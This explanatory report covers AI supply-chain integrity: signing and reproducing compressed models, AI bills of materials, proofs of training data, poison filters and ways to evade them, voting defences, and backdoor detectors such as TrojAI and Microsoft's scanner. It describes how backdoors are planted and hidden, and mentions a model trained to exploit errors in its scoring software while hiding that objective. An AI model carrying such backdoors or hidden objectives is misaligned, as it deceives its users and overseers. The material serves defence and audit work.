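Many people run a compressed copy of a model, often from a third party. The developer's signature on the original doesn't cover that copy. The third party can sign it, but a dishonest one could sign a backdoored copy just as easily.

A buyer could check whether a compressed model came from the signed original by compressing the original again and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in the GGUF format provide enough information to do this. Two contained no model, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed for an exact rebuild. By comparison, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a Linux operating system, can be rebuilt exactly.

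The zero is partly due to the format, which has no field for the software settings used in compression. For 148 of the 198, the original weights and any calibration data were available. In a trial on four repositories, the published information alone was never enough to reproduce files in a popular 4-bit format. Once Liu and Tsai worked out two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on standard PC processors. They also found a setting that gave identical results on every system they tested and made the model's predictions only slightly worse (perplexity rose by 0.06%).

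Exact agreement matters because legitimate rebuilds with different settings can differ slightly. If a buyer tolerates such differences, an attacker can alter up to 0.2% of the weights undetected, or more if the buyer must allow for a wider range of settings. A carefully targeted change can evade the statistical test entirely. Even a perfect rebuild doesn't help if the original was poisoned, because it reproduces the poison. This is also true of the attack described earlier, in which a model misbehaves only after compression.

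### Ingredient lists and content credentials

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software used to build an AI system. For the city's ranking, the AIBOM would list the contractor's sensor records, the clerks' codes and the base model. If officials later learned that one of these was compromised, they could look up which systems used it.

The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as ways to list the components of ordinary software. Both are formal standards, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), which argues that software lists don't capture everything an AI system depends on. Both formats now have fields for AI. Adoption is still limited, which *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes to low awareness, immature tools, competing formats and the work of keeping the lists up to date.

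Tools can generate an AIBOM automatically, but they can't supply facts that a publisher left out. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The AIBOMs' average completeness score was 54 out of 100. This average overstates their completeness, because the tool always filled in the required fields, which are worth 20 points, and no model scored below 46.6. Only 39% of the AIBOMs named any dataset, and only 211 models had a meaningful description.

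These lists came from public web pages, so they show what publishers chose to disclose, not what a city could demand in a contract. They are also unsigned copies of what the publishers typed. *AIBoMGen* takes a stronger approach by creating a signed list during training, with hashes of the data and the finished model. *AIGen* (2026) uses a language model to write part of the list, and its developers have not yet tested it in industry. A city would need to check the parts the language model wrote, since the model could fill gaps with plausible guesses.

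Content credentials do a similar job for a single image or recording. They are signed records, attached to the file, of who made it and how it was edited. If the city's cameras produced them, the vendor could tell whether someone had altered an image after the camera took it. The NSA and its partners recommend content credentials but point out that the credentials can't show whether the content is true. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites them as a working example of tracking the history of data, a field it describes as still in development.

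### What the agencies recommend

The May 2025 information sheet by NSA and its partners asks organisations to sign the original version of each dataset. Anyone who later changes the dataset should sign the new version. The agencies want signatures that will withstand quantum computers, which could break many of those in use today. A buyer should also sign a dataset on receipt, to record what it received in case of a later dispute.

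The agencies also recommend a signed, append-only ledger of changes to the data, so that no single organisation can alter it unnoticed. Lasting changes to a record, such as cropping an image, should create a new entry. The developer should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database. The agencies recognise that organisations may need to delete old material, which is awkward in an append-only ledger. One solution is to log only the hashes and keep the records elsewhere.

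In the information sheet, the agencies also ask suppliers of data and models to certify formally that their products are free from "known compromised data". The word "known" makes this a weak promise. The contractor's managers could sign the certificate honestly even if an employee had secretly changed a camera setting, or if they had never looked for problems. A more useful certificate would state what the supplier checked and what it found. The agencies come close to this when they ask suppliers to describe their filtering methods and provide evidence that the methods work.

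The Australian Cyber Security Centre's supply-chain guidance, first published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, also advises buyers to require an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) and keep it current, and to maintain a registry of model versions they have tested and approved. It says they should hold outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it, and consider a contractual right to audit suppliers. The guidance warns that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication.

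It also recommends reproducible builds, in which a supplier provides a model's components and instructions, and the buyer rebuilds the model and compares hashes. This can work for compression, as Liu and Tsai's trial shows. Training is harder to reproduce because tiny differences in how hardware does arithmetic usually give two runs different parameters, even when nobody has tampered with either.

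### Proving which data trained a model

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a way for a vendor to prove what data it used to train a model, even if the buyer can't repeat the training exactly. The vendor hands over the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. A checker then looks for signs that each batch of data produced the next saved copy.

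One sign is that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. For an example d and a saved model W, the researchers measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

If the developer trained the model on an example between two saved copies, a measure of how much the model has memorized that example should jump from the first copy to the second. By testing 1% of the examples, a checker could often detect fake copies of the model, or large amounts of data that the developer claimed to have used but hadn't.

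A cheating developer might instead search for a different dataset that produces the same model. To prevent this, the method calculates the model's random starting point and the order of the examples from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one example changes both, so the developer can't easily construct a false dataset that produces the model it wants.

These tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. A checker can also retrain from one saved copy to the next and compare the results, which takes more computation. Choi and colleagues divided one training run into 18 segments. Retraining two of them at random would take 11% of the original computing time and have an 11% chance of including the altered segment if there were only one. The checker can instead look for segments where the parameters changed unusually far, which happens with a large amount of undeclared data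 but may not with a small amount.

The researchers acknowledge that their method can't catch small additions or backdoors. The smallest addition they tested was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models contained about 420,000 tokens. The checker also needs access to the developer's data and model, which a commercial vendor might refuse to give.

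Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that last problem because they let a developer prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. But proving every training step takes a long time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an older image model. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' small language model would take more than six months, even if each step were no harder to prove than a VGG-11 step.

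Researchers have therefore tried to prove less than the whole training process. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a fine-tuned language model to its dataset with a proof that takes less than a second to produce, which is too quick to cover every calculation in training. In a method by Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to a fixed model, an auditor then chooses test examples, and the developer proves how the model performs on them. This method isn't meant to prove what data went into the model.

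| Method | What it checks | Largest model tried | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Whether the declared data fits the saved copies | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of training, plus any retraining |
| Kaizen | Every training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| *ZKPROV* | Link between a fine-tuned model and its dataset | 8 billion parameters | 0.84 seconds for one dataset |
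| Liang and colleagues | Test results of a fixed model | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

The city's ranking may be far simpler than any of these models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system that proves a developer trained a decision tree under a fairness rule, without revealing the data or the tree. If the city used a decision tree, a full proof of training might be practical.

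A third option is trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement about which program it ran on which inputs. Erfan and colleagues mention AICert, which uses such hardware to tie a model to its training settings and the hashes of its data. The hashes would reveal even one changed record if the buyer knew the hash of the correct dataset. The buyer then has to trust the chip's maker and check that the program does what it is supposed to do.

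### The missing harbour collisions

The city could use all these tools and still miss the bias described earlier, in which a camera setting leaves half of the harbour's 100 serious collisions unrecorded. The contractor signs a file of 950 harbour records, the platform logs it, and the vendor trains on exactly the data it received. Every signature is valid and every hash matches. Even a perfect proof of training would confirm only that the vendor used the incomplete data.

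| Tampering | Signed files | Signed log | Build record | Proof of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee changes a camera setting so that collisions go unrecorded | No | Only if it covers camera settings | No | No |
| Someone deletes harbour records from the platform | Yes, if the city compares them with the contractor's signed file | Yes | No | No |
| A clerk codes serious collisions as minor | No | Shows who entered the code, not that it is wrong | No | No |
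| The vendor leaves 50 harbour records out of training | No | No | Only if the vendor reports it | Yes with trusted hardware or a full cryptographic proof, probably not with the statistical tests |
| Someone replaces the finished model on its way to the city | Yes | Yes, if it lists released models | Yes | Yes, if the city checks that the proof matches the file |

Provenance records and signatures are used to compare a later version of data with an earlier one, so they can't expose a falsehood in the first version. If a contractor signs a false sensor reading and sends it on unchanged, the reading passes all of these checks.

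Signing reports closer to the event helps a little. If each camera signed and numbered its own reports, the platform would detect a gap if someone at the contractor deleted one. But a camera configured to ignore a collision never creates a report, so the numbering has no gap. The city would still need the ambulance log or another independent source to find the missing collision.

### What the records are good for afterwards

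Defenders of provenance can reply that investigators need records even if those records didn't prevent the attack. Suppose the city eventually finds the missing collisions in the ambulance log. Without signatures, the contractor could claim that it sent all 100 and the platform lost half. A signed file with only 50 disproves this and shows that the platform, the clerks and the vendor didn't lose the rest. If the contractor also logs its camera settings, the city can find out when someone changed them and from which account.

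Provenance records and signatures identify the account or key used to make a change, but a colleague of its owner or an intruder might have used it. They also don't show whether the change was deliberate. A contractor that controls its own log could rewrite it undetected unless the city had kept recent hashes of the log.

The records also make a recall faster. The city can search its AIBOMs for the faulty dataset and withdraw every model trained on it. The regional road authority's model is harder to find because it was trained on the city's published rankings, not directly on the sensor data. Its AIBOM would have to name the version of the city's model that produced those rankings, and that model's AIBOM would have to name the dataset. Such links between signed models are the second of CoSAI's three maturity levels. If either link is missing, the search stops there, and the authority may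 keep underfunding road safety at the harbour after the city has fixed its own model.

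## Screening training data and limiting its influence

A signature can't show that a record is true, so a vendor that receives properly signed data still has to decide what to train on. It can look for poisoned records and delete them, or train in a way that limits how much a few records can change the model.

### Ways to spot a suspicious record

The simplest filters delete outliers. They average the records under each label, measure each record's distance from its label's average, and discard the furthest few per cent. This removes obvious errors, such as a car that a faulty sensor clocked at 900 km/h. But *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes that outlier filters assume poisoned records lie far from clean ones, and an attacker can design poisoned records that lie close to them.

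Another type of filter compares each record with the records most similar to it. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Deep k-NN, which flags a record if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours. This can catch clean-label poison. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that a neural network represents it much like photographs of cats, its "dog" label will differ from the "cat" labels of its neighbours.

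A vendor can also train a first model on all the data and examine the numbers it computes internally for each record. A backdoored model responds to the trigger in poisoned records, so its internal values for them may form a small cluster apart from those for clean records with the same label. The vendor deletes the cluster and trains again. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) applies a similar idea to recordings of spoken commands, using a model trained without labels. In most tests the filter removed over 98% of the poison, and never removed more than 8% of the clean data. Even so, a few dozen leftover poisoned recordings were enough to sharply raise the attack's success rate, while accuracy stayed near 95%.

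The number of poisoned records a filter misses can matter more than the percentage it removes. A filter that catches 98.4% of poisoned documents leaves 80 out of 5,000, but 800 out of 50,000. Souly and colleagues' simple backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250.

Some filters screen records by their source. The self-learning firewall in *WAPP* doesn't need data known to be clean. It ignores requests that the existing firewall flagged or the application rejected, and it bans a source after three flags. It writes a rule for a page only after it has at least 50 requests from at least 50 addresses, and it ignores bursts of traffic shorter than 12 hours.

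The researchers tested the filter on 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests. The learned rules let in 35% of test attacks without the filter and 9% with all seven of its checks on, although 40 of the poisoned requests still reached the training data. The most useful check was the 90% rule for special characters described earlier, which examines a request's content rather than its source. A simulated attacker who used 60 addresses for more than 12 hours passed the source checks, but the character check stopped him.

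### Attacks designed to pass the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters against attackers who planned for them. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. Two measured a record's distance from the class averages, one measured its distance to its nearest neighbours, one looked for records that didn't fit the main patterns in the data, and one looked for records that an initial model fitted badly.

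With these filters in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The attacks put many copies of the poison in just a few places, so every poisoned record had close neighbours. They also constrained the poison to stay within the filters' thresholds. To get past the filter based on a first model, the attacker chose a bad model for the victim to learn, then picked records that this model would fit well.

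The attacker in these experiments had large advantages, since he knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and the victim used simple linear models. When the victim trained its model in a way the attacker didn't expect, the filter based on a first model prevented much of the damage. The filters also stopped every older attack that Koh and colleagues tried, so they are still worth running against an attacker who hasn't planned for them.

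Later defences try to make evasion harder. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes a method in which two networks train side by side, each on the records that the other fits best, which tends to exclude records with false labels. According to the survey, such methods may need representative trusted data, and an attacker can still defeat them by making poisoned records fit as well as clean ones.

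*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results for a filter that needs no labelled examples of poison. The filter screens pairs of images and captions, on the assumption that a small set of poisoned records must repeat some pattern for the model to learn it. It looks for phrases that recur across unrelated images, and for captions that would match similar images better with one phrase deleted. It ranks every record on several such measures and removes those near the top of several rankings. Across 19 attacks, it removed on average 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data.

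Despite these averages, the filter failed seriously in some tests. In one attack, it caught 91% of the poison, but deleting only that portion still left the attack working 79% of the time. In another, rewording the poison in two ways cut the share the filter caught from 100% to 13%. In a test that varied the amount of poison, the filter missed it at all four levels below 5%. An attacker who wants to bias a system unnoticed may well stay below 5%.

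In Han and colleagues' method, an expert confirms a small number of records as clean or poisoned, and a program compares the rest with them. In tests with 500 poisoned photographs and no trigger, the method found at least 480 and discarded less than 2% of the training data. The spread of verified clean examples across classes mattered more than their number, so a city would want some from every district. But the method also needs confirmed examples of poison, which a city that has never detected an attack won't have.

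Experts can also miss poisoned data. Han and colleagues cite a study by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels had not been changed. The same study tested five defences that rely on a supposedly clean reference set, and their performance collapsed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned.

Some poison may be undetectable in individual records. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the subliminal-learning effect described earlier and report that their attack survived 11 data-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every record. They also report that, unlike the original effect, the attack works regardless of which model produced the data and which one trains on it. They recommend adding checks on the finished model.

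### When a filter removes honest records

Honest records from a small group can look as unusual as poisoned ones. Suppose the harbour's records are complete, with 100 serious collisions among 1,000 incidents, and the vendor's filter discards the most unusual 5% of the city's 50,000 records. If the filter discards 50 of the harbour's serious collisions and keeps its other records, the vendor trains on 950 harbour records that include only 50 serious collisions. It would have had the same data if the contractor had withheld the other 50.

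A report on the filter's work could easily miss this loss. The filter removed 2,500 records, and the harbour's 50 are 2% of them, the same as the harbour's share of all records. The vendor would see the loss only by breaking down the removals by both district and severity.

A filter that flags records whose labels differ from those of most of their nearest neighbours can flag correct records and pass false ones. Suppose 20 similar harbour collisions are correctly coded as serious, similar records from elsewhere are coded as minor, and the filter checks 50 neighbours. Each of the 20 has at most 19 neighbours that agree with it and at least 31 that don't, so the filter flags it. If an attacker adds 40 false records that match one another, each has 39 neighbours that agree with it, so all 40 pass.

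Filters also remove data when none of it is poisoned. Li and colleagues' filter removed 5% to 10% of clean collections from a single source and 20% of one that mixed several sources, as a city's data platform does. They warn that a filter may remove more from some sources than others, and that a removal doesn't prove bad intent. The character check in *WAPP* also blocked legitimate comments. Only 27% of them contained an apostrophe, for example, so the learned rule excluded apostrophes.

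The vendor could limit removals to 5% of each combination of district and severity, which would protect 95 of the harbour's 100 serious collisions. But the limit would also protect false records that an attacker adds to that group. If he adds 20 to the 100 real records, the filter can remove only six of the 120, so at least 14 false ones would remain.

### Limits on sources and on speed

A developer who doesn't know which records are poisoned can still limit an attacker's influence by capping how many records each source may contribute. The intruder in the earlier backup-tool example produced 300 of the 320 alerts about the tool. If the security provider uses at most ten alerts about any one tool from each client, and no other client exceeds that, his share falls to 10 out of 30. But a client that really does make hundreds of backups will also have most of its alerts ignored, and the model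 may keep raising false alarms about those backups.

A per-source cap works only if an attacker can't easily pose as many sources. Becoming a second client of a security provider requires a contract, but a second internet address is cheap. In the *WAPP* tests, a cap of 30 requests per address made no measurable difference. Because the city has only one sensor contractor, it could cap each camera instead, but the contractor controls all the cameras.

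Developers can also limit how quickly new data affects the model. If the city's vendor waits three months before training on a record, someone can compare the contractor's data with the ambulance logs and insurance claims that have arrived by then. A security provider can't wait that long, because its model would miss new malware in the meantime.

If the vendor instead retrains every month on equal amounts of data from the last 12 months, an attacker who controls the whole feed for one month controls about 8% of the training data and needs more than six months to control a majority. Like the moving baselines described earlier, this slows the model's response to legitimate changes as much as to malicious ones. The vendor can also run each new version alongside the old one before anyone acts on the new version's output. *WAPP* does this with new firewall rules. Comparing the two versions would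 reveal a sudden change in one district but might miss a gradual one.

### Separate models for separate parts of the data

Federated systems limit a participant's influence through the robust averages described earlier. A developer that holds all the records can go further and prove a limit. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash of each record to assign it to one of k parts, then trains a separate model on each part and has the models vote on every new case.

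An inserted or deleted record changes only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, each change can narrow the gap by at most two, because a vote may move from one to the other. Apart from a small adjustment for ties, the number of changes that can't alter the answer is

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 101 models vote 70 to 31 that an incident is serious. The gap is 39, so r is 19. After 19 changes the vote could be 51 to 50 at worst, and the answer stands. A twentieth could make it 50 to 51. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the guarantee covers only nine altered records.

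The guarantee holds only if each record is assigned to a part based on that record alone and training on the same data always produces the same model. It fails if a step before training uses the whole dataset, such as rescaling every value by the overall average, because one record could then affect every model. It also doesn't cover poison in a base model that all k models share. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

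Accuracy falls because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on three standard image collections. The last column shows how many training images could be inserted or deleted while the vote stayed provably correct for half of the test images.

| Task | Models | Images per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
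|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German road signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Handwritten digits are so easy to classify that a model can learn a good deal from 50 images, and the guarantee covers hundreds of changes to the training data. On the harder tasks, adding models weakened the guarantee and made the vote less accurate, because poorly trained models disagree more.

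Even a unanimous vote of 101 models guarantees an answer against only 50 changes to the training data. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 models that all agree, which is impractical for large language models. An attack with 250 documents might still fail against 101 models. Spread evenly, the documents would put only two or three in each model's share of the training data, which is probably too few to plant a backdoor, though that is a guess.

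Small groups get the weakest protection. Dividing the harbour's 100 serious collisions among 101 models gives each model about one. The models would probably disagree about harbour incidents, so their vote would be less accurate and the guarantee would cover few or no changes to the training data.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee somewhat by using each record to train several models, assigned in a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean records to predict accurately, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned records in a training set of N. If this is right, voting among separately trained models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided the models use the most data-efficient learner.

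The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on the small photographs, the vote was 89.0% accurate and tolerated 392 flipped labels for half of the test images. This would suit a city worried about clerks who miscode collisions, but not one worried about its sensor contractor, who could change the sensor data as well.

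### What each defence needs

| Defence | What it assumes about the data | Who must hold the raw records |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier and neighbour filters | Clean records outnumber poisoned ones, including among similar records | Whoever runs the filter before training |
| Filters based on a first model | Poison is a small, distinct minority of each class | The developer, who trains twice |
| Comparison with verified examples | Almost no mistakes in the verified set, whatever the share of poison elsewhere | The developer and the expert who inspects records |
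| Source checks and caps | The attacker controls few of the sources | Someone who can see which source sent each record |
| Delayed or staged retraining | Independent evidence arrives, or the attack ends, before poison dominates | Whoever stores the records during the wait |
| Separate models that vote | Fewer changed records than the guarantee covers | The developer, with each record kept separate |

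The city's vendor can use most of these defences only if the data platform exports individual records rather than totals. Source checks also require each exported record to include the camera it came from. A city that receives only the finished model can't use any of these defences itself.

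## Auditing a finished model and repairing a poisoned one

A city that receives only a finished model can still test it, but what an auditor can find depends on their access. Some auditors can only send the model inputs and read its answers, while others also have its parameters, or its parameters and the training data.

### Tests that need only the model's answers

The most direct test for silent bias is to measure the miss rate separately for each group. By the earlier calculation, the auditor needs about 176 true incidents from each district.

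The labels should come from a trusted reference set, which is labelled test data that the auditor collects and keeps away from the model's suppliers. The city could build one from ambulance logs and insurance claims. The security provider can't rely on its old verdicts, because nobody investigated most of the low-ranked alerts. It can instead stage attacks on its clients' networks, with their consent, so it knows the correct label for every alert those attacks raise.

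The official guidance mentioned earlier warns that poisoned reference data makes the comparison invalid. Suppose the model misses 20 of the harbour's 100 serious collisions, and 16 of those 20 are among the 50 that the contractor withheld. A reference set from the contractor's cameras would contain only the other 50 collisions. The model would miss 4 of them, a rate of 8%, which is below the normal 10%. The city also has to keep the set secret, because a vendor who has the test cases can train on them.

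An auditor can test the direct effect of one attribute without any labels. The auditor takes real incidents, changes only the district, and compares the scores. Over n incidents, the average effect is

D = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ, harbour) − f(xᵢ, centre)]

where f is the model's score and xᵢ is everything else about incident i. In the earlier example, someone changed the number that the model adds for one district from −0.1 to −0.9, and a single pair of inputs would expose the size of that penalty. The auditor would still have to judge whether it was justified, because districts really do differ. The test also misses indirect bias. If the model has learned to rank collisions with lorries low, and lorries are common at the harbour, changing the district makes no difference.

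Auditors can compare the model with one from an independent supplier and start by checking the harbour incidents that the two rank very differently. Agreement between the models is less reassuring if both vendors trained on the city's records or fine-tuned the same base model.

These tests reveal a backdoor only if the auditor happens to include the trigger. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² different five-token triggers. The auditor's odds are better than that number suggests, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model tested in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

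### Searching the parameters for a trigger

With the parameters, an auditor can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the answer, and so search for a trigger systematically. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, looks for the smallest change δ that pushes almost any image x into a chosen class t. It minimises

average of L(f(x + δ), t) + λ|δ|

where L is low when the model answers t, and λ penalises large changes. The program repeats this for every class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

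Triggers are harder to search for in text because a program can't change a word slightly. A method called BAIT looks for the attacker's answer instead. A model trained to give one fixed sentence tends to complete that sentence once it has the first token, whatever the prompt was. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one and checks whether the model's continuation has unusually high probability.

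Another approach examines a model's parameters without running the model. It calculates statistics for each layer, such as the parameters' average and spread, and trains a classifier on them to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. To train it, the auditor needs a collection of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored, which a city with one custom-built ranking model won't have.

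### The TrojAI results

The largest public test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams built detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams hadn't seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. They measure detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 for guessing).

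| Type of model | Parameter statistics (AUC) | Trigger search, best team in each round (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and hostile traffic | 0.72 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| Image classifiers | n/a | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Text classifiers and similar | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Game-playing agents | 0.95 to 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Large language models | n/a | 1.00 |

If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a buyer who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 95% of backdoored models with a detector whose AUC is 0.99, but about 19% with one whose AUC is 0.71. The 0.71 figure came from models that classify network traffic, which are the closest in the programme to what the security provider uses.

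The perfect score on language models came under favourable conditions, since the triggers and the attackers' answers were fixed strings and the organisers used only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because an attacker can use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation as the trigger.

Detectors also transferred poorly, and several that did well in one image round did badly on models from the next. Yan, Mo and colleagues similarly argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that high accuracy on standard benchmarks does not show whether a detector would find backdoors in the wild.

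Finding a trigger doesn't prove an attack. Clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans".

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced a scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples.

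The scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in full, gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different settings. It then looks for strings that recur across the outputs and tests each one as a possible trigger. When a trigger is real, the model tends to make little connection between it and the rest of the prompt, produce more predictable output, and give a different answer from its usual one. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs and checks whether any of the top ten changes the model's behaviour.

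It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed answer, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had poisoned all but two themselves.

On the same backdoored models, BAIT did worse than its developers had reported. Its detection rate on one family of models was 77%, compared with 83% for the scanner. The comparison needs some caution because BAIT's reported rate on another family, which had six models, was 42.8%, and no whole number of detections out of six gives that rate.

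The last step of the scan is less general than the rest. The researchers used one measure for fixed answers and another for insecure code, so an auditor worried about some other behaviour would have to design a new one. For the security provider's assistant, that measure might be how often the model calls a known attack routine.

A trigger based on meaning could evade the scanner much earlier. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. The experiment tested whether the model leaks its trigger, using a single sampling setting, and didn't run the full scanner.

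Attackers can also adapt to a published method. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the parameters alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The same method recovered no part of the trigger in 16 attempts against an attacker who had planned for it.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Another kind of audit examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. The simplest version is a linear probe. The auditor averages the activations for inputs with the trigger and subtracts the average for inputs without it to get a direction v. The score for a new input with activations h is v · h, and a high score suggests that the trigger is present.

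In tests on 40 TrojAI language models, the median AUC of the best probe for each backdoor was 0.993. Probes did worse, averaging 0.865, when training had placed the attacker's answer anywhere after the trigger instead of immediately after it. All of the probes needed labelled examples containing the trigger, so they can detect only known triggers.

Other findings suggest that defenders can easily look for the wrong thing inside a model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin trigger. Language probes classified the activations as English through most of the later layers, so a defender looking for early signs of French would have missed the switch. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in similar models, but some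 of these features didn't control the behaviour, so disabling them wouldn't necessarily stop it.

Neural Cleanse, BAIT, Microsoft's scanner, Khilar's method and trigger probes all look for a trigger or the answer it produces, so they would miss the harbour bias, which has no trigger. A classifier based on parameter statistics could in principle learn to recognise biased models, but TrojAI trained and tested such classifiers on backdoors.

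### Exercises with a planted flaw

In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a machine-learning security conference, teams tried to make the triggers in an image classifier recognisable to people. The organisers planted 16 backdoors, told the teams about 12 of them and kept four secret. They then showed the teams' reconstructed triggers to 100 people and asked them to pick the matching description from eight options.

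Reese and colleagues report detailed results on the 12 disclosed backdoors for the entry that placed second. On average, 59% of people recognised its small patches and 63% recognised its everyday objects, such as a fork. Only 12.5% recognised triggers that changed the style of the whole image, which is the rate expected from guessing.

In the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scored its answers. This behavior had no trigger. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The exercise involved only one model and four teams, but it suggests that access to the training data can matter a lot.

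The security provider has its own training data, so it could retrain the alert ranking without some of its clients' records and see what changes. In the backup-tool example, alerts about the tool would rise in the ranking once the intruder's 300 alerts were removed. If only one of 40 clients is responsible, the provider could identify it in about six retrainings by leaving out half of the remaining suspects each time.

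### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can defeat any efficient audit, meaning one whose computing time stays manageable as the problem grows.

Their first construction works on any classifier. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature. If one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it answers normally. Without the secret key, an auditor who can only query the model has practically no chance of finding an input that sets off the backdoor. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, and it doesn't cover auditors who can inspect the model itself, who might notice the check.

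The second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the parameters and the training data. It works on certain simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. The attacker draws these numbers from a rigged distribution and then trains the model honestly. Distinguishing the rigged numbers from ordinary ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution.

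Neither construction helps an attacker who can only add or alter training records, because both require control over how the model is built. A buyer could make the second attack harder by requiring the vendor to derive its random numbers from a hash of the dataset, as in Choi and colleagues' method. Adding noise to inputs may also disrupt an undiscovered trigger. A labelled test can still detect silent bias in either case.

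### Tracing an error and rolling back

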